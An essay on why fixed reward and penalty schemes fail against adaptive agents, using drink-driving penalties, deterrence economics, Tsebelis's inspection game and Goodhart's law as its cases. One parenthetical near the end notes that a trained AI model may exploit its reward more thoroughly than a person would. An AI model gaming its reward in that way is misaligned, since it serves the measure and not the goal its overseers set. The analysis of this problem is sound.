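# Why fixed reward and punishment schemes fail to control adaptive agents: the case of drink-driving

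## Fixed schemes, adaptive agents and the drink-driving pattern

Drink-driving is the offence of driving with more alcohol in the body than the law allows, or while too drunk to drive properly. In many countries, legislators set rising penalties for it in advance: a fine, then loss of the driving licence, then jail for those who keep doing it. Drivers respond to these penalties, though not always by leaving the car at home. People often conclude that punishment does not work on drink-drivers, based on the cases where each penalty seems to have made no difference. The same worry arises wherever rewards and penalties are fixed beforehand for people who can learn to get around them. Drink-driving is a good test case because governments have tried so many penalties and because some of the evidence suggests that punishment does work.

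A case from Singapore has all the steps, though the last is only a charge. In 2009 a court convicted Lee Shin Nan of drink-driving, fined him S$2,800 and banned him from driving for two years. A second conviction in 2012 brought two weeks in jail, a fine of S$4,000 and a four-year ban. A third, in March 2023, brought eight weeks in jail, a fine of S$10,000 and a lifetime ban. In July 2026 he was back in court, according to The Straits Times' *Man with lifetime driving ban charged with drink driving*. Prosecutors allege that he drove drunk in September 2025, in a car he had taken without its owner's consent.

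In a similar case in Jersey, a magistrate jailed a 66-year-old man for three months on his seventh drink-driving conviction, after earlier bans and penalties had "no effect" (Yettram, *Seventh drink-driving offence earns motorist three-month prison sentence*, 2026). In this escalation pattern, a court tries a fine, then a ban, then jail, and each is said to fail.

Each step acts on something different, so the driver can adapt to each in a different way. A fine makes the next drunk trip look more expensive, but the driver keeps the car, the licence and the habit, and can carry on if they can afford to pay. A ban goes further by removing permission to drive, but the driver still has the car. The Straits Times' *Repeat drink driver gets over 4 months' jail after reoffending* (2026) describes another Singapore driver, who received a $2,500 fine and a two-year ban in July 2022. A year into the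 ban he drank, drove with his headlights off, hit a crash barrier and ended up in the path of a taxi. Jail physically stops a person from driving, but only while it lasts. After eight weeks the driver comes out to the same choices as before, with the threat of a heavier penalty.

### Limits and sanctions

Most legal limits rest on blood alcohol concentration (BAC), the amount of alcohol in a given volume of blood. When Singapore convicted Lee, its limit was 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres, or 0.08 per cent, and the matching breath limit was 35 micrograms per 100 millilitres. Parliament voted in August 2026 to cut these to 30 milligrams and 15 micrograms, as The Straits Times' *3,283 drink drivers disqualified between 2023 and 2025* reported. Singapore and Britain also have a separate offence of being unfit to drive through drink, which a driver can commit while below the limit. Honest John's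 *Groundhog Day* (2026), an article on a British motoring site, gives the minimum ban for either offence as 12 months.

According to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, every US state uses some mix of the standard court sanctions for drink-driving: loss of the licence, fines, jail and community service. *A Guide to the Use of Penalties to Improve Road Safety* (Sakashita, Fleiter and colleagues, 2021) adds penalty points that build up towards a ban, seizure of the car, treatment programmes, and the ignition interlock, a breath tester wired to the car that stops it from starting if the driver has been drinking.

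### What makes a scheme fixed

A fixed scheme is a set of rewards or penalties, together with its rules of detection, that does not respond to how the people under it adapt. California's penalties of 1987 are a clear example. Laurence, in *The Origins and Development of Penalties for Drunk Drivers in California*, sets out the ranges for drivers who had injured nobody:

| Offence | Jail | Fine (US dollars) | Licence suspension |
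|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 days to 6 months | 390 to 1,000 | 6 months |
| Second | 90 days to 1 year | 390 to 1,000 | 18 months |
| Third | 120 days to 1 year | 390 to 1,000 | 3 years |
| Fourth | 180 days to 1 year | 390 to 1,000 | 4 years |

It is tempting to call this scheme responsive, since the penalty grows each time the driver comes back. But the legislature wrote all four rows before the driver's first drink. The only thing that moves anyone down the table is another conviction. A driver who has switched to back roads, or started borrowing a brother's car, stays exactly where he was. (The fine, oddly, does not rise at all.)

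Singapore's scheme also uses the alcohol reading. For a first offence that harmed nobody, judges start from a fine of $2,000 to $4,000 and a driving ban of 24 to 30 months at the lowest readings, and from $8,000 to $10,000 and 48 to 60 months at the highest. Jail becomes compulsory on a second conviction, and the default on a third is a lifetime ban.

No real scheme is completely fixed. In *Lee Shin Nan v Public Prosecutor*, Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon (2023) dismissed Lee's appeal and told judges sentencing repeat offenders to weigh the time since the last conviction and any trend towards heavier drinking or greater danger. Legislatures also revise penalties. California cut its minimum jail term for a first offence from 90 days to 30 in the mid-1930s because, according to the official explanation quoted by Laurence, juries would not convict when the penalty was too harsh. "Fixed" therefore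 means fixed between revisions. A scheme can go a long time without being revised, and offenders are not the only people who adapt during that time.

### Three ways to adapt

An adaptive agent is a person, firm or trained computer system that changes its behaviour in response to rewards and penalties. Drivers facing a drink-driving law can change their behaviour in three ways.

One response is to obey the law by drinking less, taking a taxi or paying someone to drive the car home. Lee may have done this at times, since his lawyers offered evidence that he had hired valets to drive him home on earlier occasions. The Chief Justice reasonably found this irrelevant to the charge, but it illustrates how one person can obey the law on some nights and break it on others.

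Another is avoidance, where people put effort into escaping detection or punishment instead of obeying. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, describes law enforcement in practice as half what the government does to catch violators and half what violators do to escape, and complains that theorists have mostly ignored the second half. Avoidance can come before detection, as when a driver picks a route without a roadblock, or after it. If a speed camera does not photograph the driver, for instance, an offender can pass the penalty points to someone with a clean record.

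The Straits Times' *Driver who drank gin after car accident to mask breath alcohol level* reports a stranger example. A man crashed into a pillar at his condominium and, while waiting for the police, drank most of a large shaker of gin to make any later test worthless as evidence of how much alcohol was in his body when he drove. A court fined him $8,000 for obstructing the course of justice and banned him from driving for three years. The ban falls within the range where judges start for a first drink-driving offence at the reading he eventually gave.

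The remaining possibility is to satisfy the measure without serving the goal. Legislators want sober, safe driving, but what the police can measure is alcohol in breath or blood, so the reading serves as a proxy, something a scheme measures in place of what its designer wants. A driver who handles drink badly can stop just short of the limit and still be dangerous, which is one use for the separate offence of being unfit to drive. Interlocks leave a similar gap. A driver can give clean samples in the car that has the device, and drive drunk in one that does not. (Goodhart's law is the general form of the problem: a measure tends to lose its link with the goal once people use it as a target.)

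These responses can be hard to tell apart from outside, because in every case the penalty has changed what the driver does. *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, an article on sanctions in general, offers a test. Changing one's conduct to escape a penalty is sometimes just deterrence, but the law has failed if the new conduct offends against its purpose as much as the old conduct did. By that test, a penalty succeeds if it leads a driver to take a taxi, but not if it leads them to drive on back roads instead of main roads.

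### Certainty, severity and speed

Deterrence is the prevention of crime by the threat of punishment. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from NIJ, the research institute of the US Department of Justice, describes it as a theory of choice in which people weigh the benefits of a crime against its disadvantages. Gary Becker's economic model of crime uses the same comparison. The comparison depends on three properties of a punishment, for which Nagin gives the usual definitions in *Deterrence*.

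Certainty is the probability that a person who commits the offence will receive a legal penalty. Police stopped Lee at a roadblock; on a street without one he would probably have gone unpunished. Nagin points out that certainty is a chain of probabilities, including the probability that the police catch the driver and the probability that a court convicts a driver they have caught. Suppose that police catch the driver on one drunk trip in 200 and that nine in ten of those cases end in conviction. The chance of punishment is then 0.45 per cent a trip. Convicting every driver caught would raise it only to 0.5 per cent, whereas doubling the number caught would raise it to 0.9 per cent. Drivers respond to the chance as they perceive it, which may be very different from the true figure.

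Severity is how heavy the penalty is. Eight weeks in jail is more severe than two, and a lifetime driving ban is more severe than a four-year one. The same penalty can affect people very differently. Sakashita and colleagues note that a fine that hurts a poor driver may mean nothing to a rich one, who might mind penalty points more.

Speed means how soon punishment follows the offence. The driver who hit the crash barrier in July 2023 received his sentence in July 2026. Where police can suspend a licence at the roadside, punishment follows within minutes. Nagin argues that it is unclear, even in theory, whether faster punishment is more frightening. Anyone would rather pay a fine later than sooner, but someone facing a jail term may reasonably want to get it over with.

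A punishment can also deter two groups. General deterrence is the effect of the threat on everyone who might offend, such as a drinker who reads about Lee's eight weeks in jail and calls a taxi. Specific deterrence is the effect of a punishment on the later behaviour of the person who received it. Despite the name, this effect need not be a reduction in offending, and Nagin thinks there are sound reasons to suspect that punishment sometimes makes people offend more. Incapacitation prevents drink-driving by keeping the offender in jail, whether or not the penalty deters him.

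Lee's record shows how hard it is to judge specific deterrence from a single case. More than ten years passed between his second conviction and the offence that led to his third. Two weeks in jail may have kept him from drink-driving for a decade, or he may have driven drunk every month without the police stopping him, and nobody can tell which from the convictions alone.

### Four meanings of "fail"

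Saying that a penalty "failed" can mean at least four things. In a hypothetical town with 1,000 drunk trips a week, the legislature introduces a short jail term for drink-driving and the number drops to 600.

The jail term has failed if success means eliminating drink-driving, but a town with 400 fewer drunk trips a week has not wasted its effort. Jacobs (1989), in *Part III, Institution Building in the Social Control of Drunk Driving*, thinks that no increase in punishment could eliminate the offence, and that the realistic goal is a marginal decrease.

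Now suppose that the legislature doubles the jail term and the number stays at 600. The heavier penalty prevents no more trips than the lighter one, which still prevents 400. Nagin illustrates this with two curves that relate the crime rate to the length of a sentence. The curves meet at no sentence and again at the current sentence, so the total effect of the current sentence is the same on both. Beyond that point, one keeps falling and the other is nearly flat. Someone who knows only the total effect therefore cannot tell which curve describes the town, and a finding that longer sentences do nothing more does not show that the existing sentence does nothing.

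Or perhaps 300 of the 400 missing trips now take place in the next town, where there are fewer roadblocks. This is displacement, the movement of an offence to another place, time or form where enforcement is weaker. The true reduction is then 100 trips, and an evaluator who counted only within the town limits would report four times that number.

Finally, a few dozen people may make most of the 600 remaining trips and drive just as they did before. In that case, the penalty has failed with a persistent minority and worked on much of the rest of the town. Jacobs suspects that chronic offenders do not weigh the consequences of offending in the first place. Rod Dennis of the RAC, a British motoring organisation, similarly told Honest John that disqualification alone "does little to prevent some convicted drink-drivers reoffending". His claim covers only some offenders, and only disqualification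 without other measures.

Evidence that a penalty has failed in one of these senses does not show that it has failed in the others, so the following sections treat them separately. The escalation pattern in court cases concerns almost entirely the persistent minority, because a driver who pays one fine and never drinks and drives again has no second hearing for reporters to cover. Singapore's courts disqualified 3,283 drink-drivers between 2023 and 2025, but only 40 of them for life, the default on a third conviction, according to government figures in The Straits Times. This might mean that most drivers stop after one or two punishments, or that most of those who continue have not yet been caught again.

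## Theory: penalties when offenders and police both adapt

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than the same time and money would bring them elsewhere. On this view, offenders need not have unusual motives. Their benefits and costs simply differ from other people's. For a driver who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the rule fits on one line:

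drive drunk if b > p × F

Here b is what the trip is worth to the driver compared with getting home some other way, p is the probability of punishment, and F is the penalty in money. With a 1 per cent chance of a $1,000 fine, a drunk trip costs an average of $10 in fines. A driver who would pay $15 to avoid leaving the car in town therefore takes the risk, but would call a taxi if avoiding that were worth only $5.

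Only the product of p and F matters in this rule, and raising F costs much less than raising p. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine, which deters as much as a certain loss of $100. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10,000 fine carries the same expected loss and needs perhaps a tenth of the policing. Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, summarizes Becker's advice as combining the highest possible penalties with the lowest possible chance of catching offenders.

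Becker noted that people with experience of the courts commonly say the chance of punishment affects crime more than its size does, but he could find no prominent theory that explained why. Ordinary caution makes this harder to explain, because a cautious person fears one chance in a hundred of losing $10,000 more than one chance in ten of losing $1,000, so severity should have the stronger effect. Part of the answer may be that drivers and the police can both lower p, the chance of punishment.

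### Drivers who can lower their risk

Suppose a driver knows a detour along back roads that costs $6 in time and petrol and halves the chance of punishment. If the fine is $1,000, the detour isn't worth taking, because it cuts the expected fine from $10 to $5 but raises the expected cost of the trip from $10 to $11. If the fine is $5,000, the detour cuts the expected fine from $50 to $25 and the expected cost of the trip from $50 to $31, so it is worth taking.

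| Chance of punishment on the main road | Fine | Chance on the detour | Cost by main road | Cost by detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000 | 0.5% | $10 | $11 |
| 1% | $5,000 | 0.5% | $50 | $31 |
| 5% | $1,000 | 2.5% | $50 | $31 |
| 5% | $1,000 | 5% | $50 | $56 |

The legislature multiplied the fine by five, but the cost of offending only tripled. A driver who values the trip at $40 would have stayed off the road if it cost $50, but still drives because it costs $31. The switch comes at an expected fine of $12. Each extra dollar of expected fine adds a dollar to the cost of a drunk trip below that point, but only 50 cents above it.

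Police also catch a smaller share of those who still offend. Suppose drivers make 1,000 drunk trips under the old fine and police catch ten. The new fine cuts drunk trips to 700, all on back roads, and police catch three or four. Convictions have fallen by about 65 per cent and drunk trips by 30 per cent, so anyone who judges the new fine by convictions will think it more than twice as effective as it is.

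Raising the chance of detection has the same problem, as the third row of the table shows. Making five times as many checks on the main road, with the detour still half as risky, again brings the cost of a drunk trip to $31. But police can choose where the extra checks go. If they patrol the back roads as heavily as the main road, the detour no longer lowers the risk, and the cost rises to the full $50. A legislature cannot aim a fine at the detour, because taking a back road breaks no extra law. Certainty therefore has an advantage over severity, but only where the police know the ways round their checks and can afford to close them.

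### Why penalties climb from fines to jail

A fine cannot take more than the driver owns. Stigler's limiting case is a court that seizes all of the offender's property. If a driver owns $3,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of being punished, a fine of either $3,000 or $100,000 adds $30 to the expected cost of a drunk trip. If the trip is worth $40 to him, no fine will stop him at that level of policing. To deter him, the state must either catch more drivers, which costs money every year, or threaten a penalty other than a fine.

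After fines, the obvious next penalty is a driving ban, which costs the state little and takes away a licence that most drivers value. But a ban has its full effect only on a driver who obeys it. Suppose that two years without driving would cost someone $8,000, and that driving anyway carries a 10 per cent chance, over the whole two years, of a further penalty worth $5,000. For a driver prepared to ignore the ban, its expected cost is only $500. The low chance of punishment weakens the ban just as it weakened the fine. Bans also have an upper limit, just as fines are limited by an offender's savings. Once a court has banned Lee Shin Nan for life, it cannot make the ban any longer.

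Jail can still be used when an offender has no money or licence left to lose, but the state has to pay for it, whereas a fine brings money in. Becker puts American public spending on corrections at just over $1 billion in 1965. This expense is a reason to leave jail until last. Stigler gives a reason to start with a light penalty, which is that a first offender may have offended almost by accident and may be very unlikely to do it again. A heavy penalty would then cost the state a good deal and prevent little.

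Stigler also compares sentencing with statistical inference. A court estimates how prone someone is to offend from a sample of their past conduct, and a larger sample gives a better estimate. This is a sensible defence of rising penalties, but the sample contains only the offences that police detect. If the chance of punishment is p on each trip, the chance of at least one conviction in n trips is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A driver who makes 100 drunk trips at 1 per cent each has a 63 per cent chance of a conviction. A driver who makes as many drunk trips but takes the detour has a 39 per cent chance. A fixed scale of rising penalties will therefore tend to punish the second driver less, although both offend equally often. Stigler expected the probability of capture to rise after each arrest, because the police learn an offender's habits. Offenders presumably learn about the police too, including where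 they put the roadblock.

Delay weakens a penalty for much the same reason that a low probability does. Tullock (1995) defined punishment as the properly discounted imprisonment that a criminal can expect. Discounting means counting a future penalty at less than its full value. Someone who discounts by 10 per cent a year treats a $1,000 fine three years away as a $751 fine today. At 50 per cent a year, which may be more realistic for someone deciding whether to drive at midnight after six drinks, the figure is $296. Nagin pointed out that the direction of delay's effect is less certain for jail.

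### Heavy penalties for lesser offences

Stigler's other objection to maximum penalties is that an offender who already faces one for a minor offence has no added penalty to deter him from a worse one. If a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. Marginal deterrence is whatever still discourages someone who has decided on the lesser offence from committing the worse one. It depends on the gap between the two penalties rather than on the size of either.

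In drink-driving, the lesser offence might be driving just over the limit and the worse one driving far over it. With fines of $1,000 and $6,000 and a 1 per cent chance of punishment, the extra drinks add $50 to the expected fine. If the legislature raises the lower fine to $5,000, some people who would have driven slightly over the limit will stop doing so. For those who drive anyway, the extra drinks now add only $10. Singapore's sentencing scale preserves such a gap for first offenders because its penalties rise with the alcohol reading.

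The same logic applies to avoidance. A driver who sees a roadblock ahead can take the test or flee, and a heavier penalty for drink-driving makes fleeing more attractive unless the penalty for fleeing rises too. If Singapore's drink-driving penalty had been three times as heavy and its obstruction penalty the same, the man who drank gin after his crash would have been better off for doing so.

### The inspection game

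The analysis so far assumes that the police check drivers at a fixed rate. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argued that this kind of assumption is a basic mistake, which he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella can treat rain as a probability, because the decision does not affect the weather. But when drivers decide whether to speed, their choices affect the chance of meeting the police, who prefer to enforce a law when people are breaking it and to do something else when nobody is.

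Tsebelis analysed speeding as a game between the public and the police. Drink-driving has the same form. A driver gains g from driving drunk and loses F if the police check. The police spend k on each check and gain r if they catch a drunk driver. Someone who stays sober gains and loses nothing.

| | Police check | Police do not check |
|---|---|---|
| Driver drives drunk | Driver g − F, police r − k | Driver g, police 0 |
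| Driver stays sober | Driver 0, police −k | Driver 0, police 0 |

Suppose F is greater than g, so no one would drive drunk if sure of a check, and r is greater than k, so a check that finds a drunk driver is worth making. Then no pair of definite choices is stable. If police always check, drivers stay sober. Checking is then a waste, so police stop. Drivers then drink and drive again, and police start checking again.

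The only stable arrangement is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side acts unpredictably at a rate that gives the other no better choice. Call the checking rate q and the violation rate v. A driver is indifferent between driving drunk and staying sober when the gain equals the expected fine, g = qF. The police are indifferent between checking and not checking when the expected value of a catch equals the cost of a check, vr = k. Therefore:

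q = g/F and v = k/r

Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs. The fine does not appear in the formula for violations at all.

With g = 10, F = 100, k = 2 and r = 20, both rates are 10 per cent. Among 1,000 drivers, 100 drive drunk, police check 100 at random, and they catch about ten. Now double the fine to 200. Police need to check only 5 per cent of drivers to keep them indifferent, and the violation rate stays at 10 per cent. There are still 100 drunk drivers, but police catch about five. The heavier fine has halved convictions without keeping anyone off the road. (It has saved the police 50 checks, which is a real benefit, though not the one the legislature had in mind.)

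This adjustment takes time. On the day the fine doubles, police are still checking one driver in ten, so the expected fine is 20 against a gain of 10, and drunk driving drops. Suppose it falls to 4 per cent. A check then brings in 0.8 on average and costs 2, so police begin to move officers elsewhere. When the checking rate falls below 5 per cent, the gain from driving drunk again exceeds the expected fine, and violations climb back to 10 per cent. Tsebelis accepts that violations fall at first, and his claim concerns the level at which they settle.

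The same adjustment offsets rewards for good behaviour. If the town runs a cheap night bus that cuts the advantage of driving drunk from 10 to 5, and the fine is at its original 100, checking falls to 5 per cent and violations stay where they were. Changing the payoffs of the police does reduce drunk driving. A faster breath test that halves k brings violations down to 5 per cent, as does doubling the value the police place on a catch. Tsebelis (1990) made this the main policy lesson of *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*.

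That title overstates the game's result. Raising the fine has no effect on violations at the mixed equilibrium, but the existing fine has a large one. If F were 8 and the gain 10, everyone would drive drunk even if they were certain to be caught. At a fine of 12, the mixed equilibrium returns and violations fall to 10 per cent. In the game, the town is on the flatter of Nagin's two curves.

### Whether anyone plays this way

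One objection is that drivers do not decide at random whether to drink and drive. In *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, a paper on tax evasion, Chiarini and Marzano (2016) argue that they would also have no reason to. At the equilibrium, each player does equally well whatever he chooses, so he gains nothing by choosing the required mixture. His only reason to randomise would be to keep his opponent indifferent, and a tax evader has no obvious reason to want that.

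The standard answer, from the game theorist John Harsanyi, is that the players differ slightly in ways their opponents cannot see. One driver hates taxis and another is nervous at the wheel. Each makes a definite choice, and the rates q and v describe how many people make each choice. Spengler (2012), in *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game*, likewise defends reading mixed strategies as shares of a population, and credits Graetz and colleagues with a similar model of tax compliance three years before Tsebelis's article. Tsebelis also argues that drivers and police can reach the equilibrium simply by comparing how their choices turned out last time and switching to whichever worked better.

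Raising the fine also fails to reduce offending when drivers differ widely in how much they gain from drink-driving. Suppose a driver's gain from a drunk trip ranges from almost nothing to several hundred dollars. Police still find checking worthwhile until violations fall to k/r, which is 10 per cent, so they adjust their checks until only the tenth of drivers who gain the most offend. Doubling the fine lets police keep offending at 10 per cent with half the checks. Avoiding Tsebelis's result therefore requires different assumptions about the police.

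### Police who keep their word

The most important assumption is that police cannot commit themselves to a rate of checks, which would mean announcing it and keeping to it even when that is no longer in their interest. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, showed that the result fails if the policy-maker moves first. In the example, police could promise to check 11 per cent of drivers. The expected fine is then 11 against a gain of 10, and nobody drives drunk. Doubling the fine now has an effect, because police can either cut checks to 5.5 per cent and still deter these drivers, or keep checking 11 per cent and deter everyone for whom a drunk trip is worth less than 22.

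The promise is hard to keep because the police make 110 checks for every 1,000 drivers, at a cost of 2 each, and catch nobody. A commander whose superiors count arrests will want to assign those officers to other work. Tsebelis considers a rational police force facing a short-sighted public, and argues that any checking rate above g/F will end violations, after which the police will want to cut it. He is right that they will be tempted, but a police force that gives in was never committed, so his argument does not answer Hirshleifer and Rasmusen.

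Tullock objected on related grounds. He argued that Tsebelis apparently believes police sabotage the legislature's decisions to pursue their own goals, which might happen if nobody supervised them, but somebody does. This is an unfair description of the game, because a commander who moves officers from an empty roadblock to a street with burglaries is doing the job. Still, supervision is one way to make a commitment hold if supervisors insist on a set number of checks, though insisting on a set number of arrests makes matters worse.

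Andreozzi, whose variant Chiarini and Marzano mention, let the inspector commit first and found that stronger incentives for the inspector to enforce the law lead to more violations. A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose that each drunk trip costs the police 5, for the crashes they must attend. If they check 10 per cent of drivers or slightly more, everyone stays sober, and the checks cost them 0.2 per driver. If they check slightly less than 10 per cent, everyone drives drunk. The police then lose 5 per driver to crashes and gain about 1.8 from catches, for a net loss of about 3.2, so deterrence is clearly the better policy for them.

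If the value of a catch rises from 20 to 60, letting everyone drive drunk brings in 5.8 per driver from catches, a net gain of 0.8, so the police do better by keeping their checks just too rare to deter. In the original game, the same reward would have cut violations from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent. The all-or-nothing jump comes from assuming identical drivers, but police who are rewarded for catches do have an interest in people continuing to offend.

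Rewards for catches can also get innocent people punished. If a sober driver faces a chance e of wrongful conviction, staying sober reduces the expected penalty by only (p − e) × F, so the penalty deters less. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021) finds that theft is lowest when rewards for success are balanced with penalties for misconduct. Very strong penalties for wrongful arrest make police too cautious, and very weak ones lead to careless investigations, both of which weaken deterrence.

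### Large changes and choices by degree

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen found that, even without commitment, the fine is irrelevant only if the players face all-or-nothing choices and the change in payoffs is small. The first condition matters more than it seems to. In the basic game each check costs 2, however many the police make. Suppose instead that the cost of one more check is 20 × q, rising because the first patrols use officers with little else to do and later ones take officers away from burglaries. One more check then costs 2 when police check 10 per cent of drivers and 1 when they check 5 per cent.

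At a fine of 100, the rates of checking and drunk driving are both still 10 per cent. At a fine of 200, drivers are indifferent when police check 5 per cent, as before. But a check now costs only 1, so police find it worth making until violations fall to 1/20, or 5 per cent. Doubling the fine therefore halves both checking and drunk driving. Tsebelis's exact result depends on the cost of a check staying constant. If that cost rises at all with the checking rate, a higher fine deters some drunk driving.

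Franckx worked out what counts as a large change when people can break a rule to different degrees. In his model, the fines determine which two levels of behaviour a person alternates between. As long as that pair stays the same, changing the fines doesn't affect how often the person chooses each level.

Suppose a driver gains 6 from driving after three drinks and 10 from driving after eight. The fines are 80 and 100, and the police value the catches at 10 and 20. Nobody drives after three drinks, because the fine is too close to the fine for eight. At equilibrium, 10 per cent of drivers drive after eight drinks, the rest stay sober, and police check 10 per cent of drivers. Raising the top fine to 120 leaves offending unchanged and reduces checking to about 8 per cent. Raising it to 150 produces a different equilibrium, in which drivers either drive after three drinks or stay sober. Nobody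 drives after eight drinks, but offences double to 20 per cent because police gain less from catching a mild offender and so tolerate more of them.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how much safer three drinks are than eight. Someone who only counted offences would conclude that the tougher law had backfired. Doubling both of the original fines is a bigger change in the law, but it halves the checks and leaves the pattern of drinking the same. That pattern depends on the ratio between the fines, as in marginal deterrence, but here the police also adapt.

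### When the fine affects the police as well

Tsebelis also assumes that a heavier fine changes nothing for the police. Chiarini and Marzano point out that this is wrong for tax audits, because the revenue agency collects the fine. A heavier fine makes each catch worth more to the agency, so violations fall. If the police kept a fifth of every drink-driving fine, doubling the fine from 100 to 200 would raise r from 20 to 40 and cut the violation rate from 10 per cent to 5.

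A heavier penalty can make a catch worth less to the police, as it did when California's juries balked at a harsh minimum jail term. Drivers who face a heavier penalty may also hire lawyers and contest the charge, which keeps the arresting officer in court for days. If that reduces the value of a catch from 20 to 10, the violation rate doubles to 20 per cent. A severe penalty can therefore increase drunk driving even if drivers' attitudes to risk stay the same.

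Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, concluded that Tsebelis's result holds only in some cases, depending on how the players are linked. Spengler gives an example with three players: someone who may offer a bribe, an official who may return the favour, and an inspector. A heavier penalty on the official for returning the favour reduces the number of completed deals. A heavier penalty on the briber reduces bribes, but officials become so much more likely to return the favour when bribed that the number of completed deals rises.

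Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the payoffs of the basic game using findings from empirical studies. He found that severity may affect offending after all, but that prevention programmes, which offer incentives to people without a criminal record, reduce it more reliably. This comparison holds only if the authority keeps its level of enforcement constant. The condition is important because a change in enforcement cancels out both measures in Tsebelis's version. The finding is therefore best read as describing what happens before the police adjust, or where something prevents them from adjusting.

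### Which assumptions fit the roadside

Tsebelis's game closely describes an officer on patrol deciding whether to stop a car outside a bar. The officer can change habits from one night to the next, drivers cannot see how often anyone stops cars, and after a run of sober drivers the officer has good reason to move on to other work. A programme of publicised roadblocks with its own budget is closer to commitment, provided that the officers stay at their posts on nights when nobody fails the test. Drivers must also believe that the checks will happen, so police who check many cars out of sight get little deterrence from the extra work.

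Because officers have other work, the cost of roadside checks probably rises with their number, so a heavier penalty should retain some effect even where police are free to adjust how often they check. Police budgets also tend to be set for a year, and drink-driving is a small part of what they cover, so Becker's fixed probability may be a fair description for months after a new law. If police then cut checks, as Tsebelis expects, the benefit of the heavier penalty should fade.

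Tsebelis's evidence for his theory was indirect. He pointed to the lack of clear proof that heavier penalties reduce crime, quoting a 1978 review by Nagin. But penalties would also seem to have no effect if drivers had never heard of them, or if the studies were too crude to find one. Unlike these explanations, his theory predicts that police will check less after a penalty rises, so an evaluator can test it by counting checks.

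The basic game also leaves out drivers' ability to detour around roadblocks. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drivers are drunk and that a heavier fine persuades half of the drunk drivers to switch to back roads. At the roadblock on the main road, police now find 50 drunk drivers among 950, or about 5 per cent instead of 10. A check there brings in roughly 1 and costs 2, so the police have an incentive to leave, even though there are as many drunk drivers on the roads as before.

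## Theory and cases: rewards tied to a measure

A government that wants police to keep testing drivers, even on nights when everyone is sober, can set an annual target for the number of tests and withhold money if police miss it. New Zealand did this in 2024. Such a target should help with the commitment problem, because a commander loses something by sending officers away from a quiet roadblock. But the target is also a fixed scheme, and police can adapt to it just as drivers adapt to fines. It rewards the number of tests, which is only a proxy for sober driving.

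### Goodhart, Lucas and Campbell

Goodhart's law began as a comment on monetary policy at a 1975 conference called by the Reserve Bank of Australia. The economist Charles Goodhart was discussing the new policy of setting targets for the money supply, and warned that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He has since described this as a throwaway remark, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. The popular version, about measures that become targets, came later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

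Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that a pattern can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. When those institutions change, the pattern may disappear.

The Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, gives a reason for this. People take the policy they face into account when they choose what to do. A model fitted to their behaviour under one policy will therefore give misleading predictions of what they would do under another. Lucas was criticising forecasts, so his argument applies even where nobody has set a target.

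The psychologist Donald Campbell was concerned with evaluating social programmes. According to Campbell's law, the more heavily people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

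Suppose that police districts with more breath tests have always had fewer drunk drivers. Goodhart warned that a link like this may weaken once a ministry sets targets for tests. Lucas's objection is that any forecast based on the old figures assumes officers will keep choosing their shifts as they did before. Campbell's second point is that trying to raise the count could make the policing worse as well as the statistics.

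### Four ways to lose the link

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which a proxy can lose its connection with the goal when someone pushes on it hard enough.

Regressional failure happens because selecting for a high score also selects for luck. In the paper's simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. Suppose officers catch 20 drunk drivers a month on average, and a commander promotes one who caught 30. If skill and luck vary equally between officers, the best guess is that half of the officer's lead of 10 was skill, so the commander should expect about 25 the next month. This shortfall occurs with any inexact measure. The promotion was still sensible, since 25 is better than 20.

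Extremal failure happens when someone pushes a measure outside the range in which it was linked to the goal. In a town of 5,000 drivers, raising the number of tests from 1,000 a year to 2,000 mostly reaches people the police have not tested before, while raising it from 50,000 to 51,000 reaches people who have already had ten tests each. A planner who assumed that later tests would do as much good as the early ones would order far too many.

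In causal failure, the person in charge breaks the link between the measure and the goal by intervening. Convictions for drink-driving rise and fall with drunk trips as long as police effort stays the same. A minister can reduce convictions by closing roadblocks, without reducing drunk trips.

Adversarial failure involves another agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. The usual example is a story that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this history "supposed".

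Only adversarial failure needs an agent who adapts. A fixed scheme can therefore disappoint its designer when nobody under it has learned anything, and the remedy depends on which mechanism is at work. Averaging an officer's catches over a year removes much of the luck, but is no help if the officer is making them up. The mechanisms also combine, since an agent who wants a high score can exploit any weakness in the measure. (Manheim and Garrabrant were writing partly about AI, where a trained model may exploit its reward more thoroughly than a person would.)

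### Rewarding one task out of two

A reward can do harm even if everyone reports honestly. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in 1991 with their multitask model, in which a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one the employer cannot. In the simplest version, a worker on a fixed wage puts in a reasonable amount of effort and does not mind which task it goes to, so will split it as the employer asks. Even a tiny bonus for the measured task makes the worker drop the other one, because time spent on it now loses the worker money. If the measured task is worthless without the other, the employer does best to pay no bonus.

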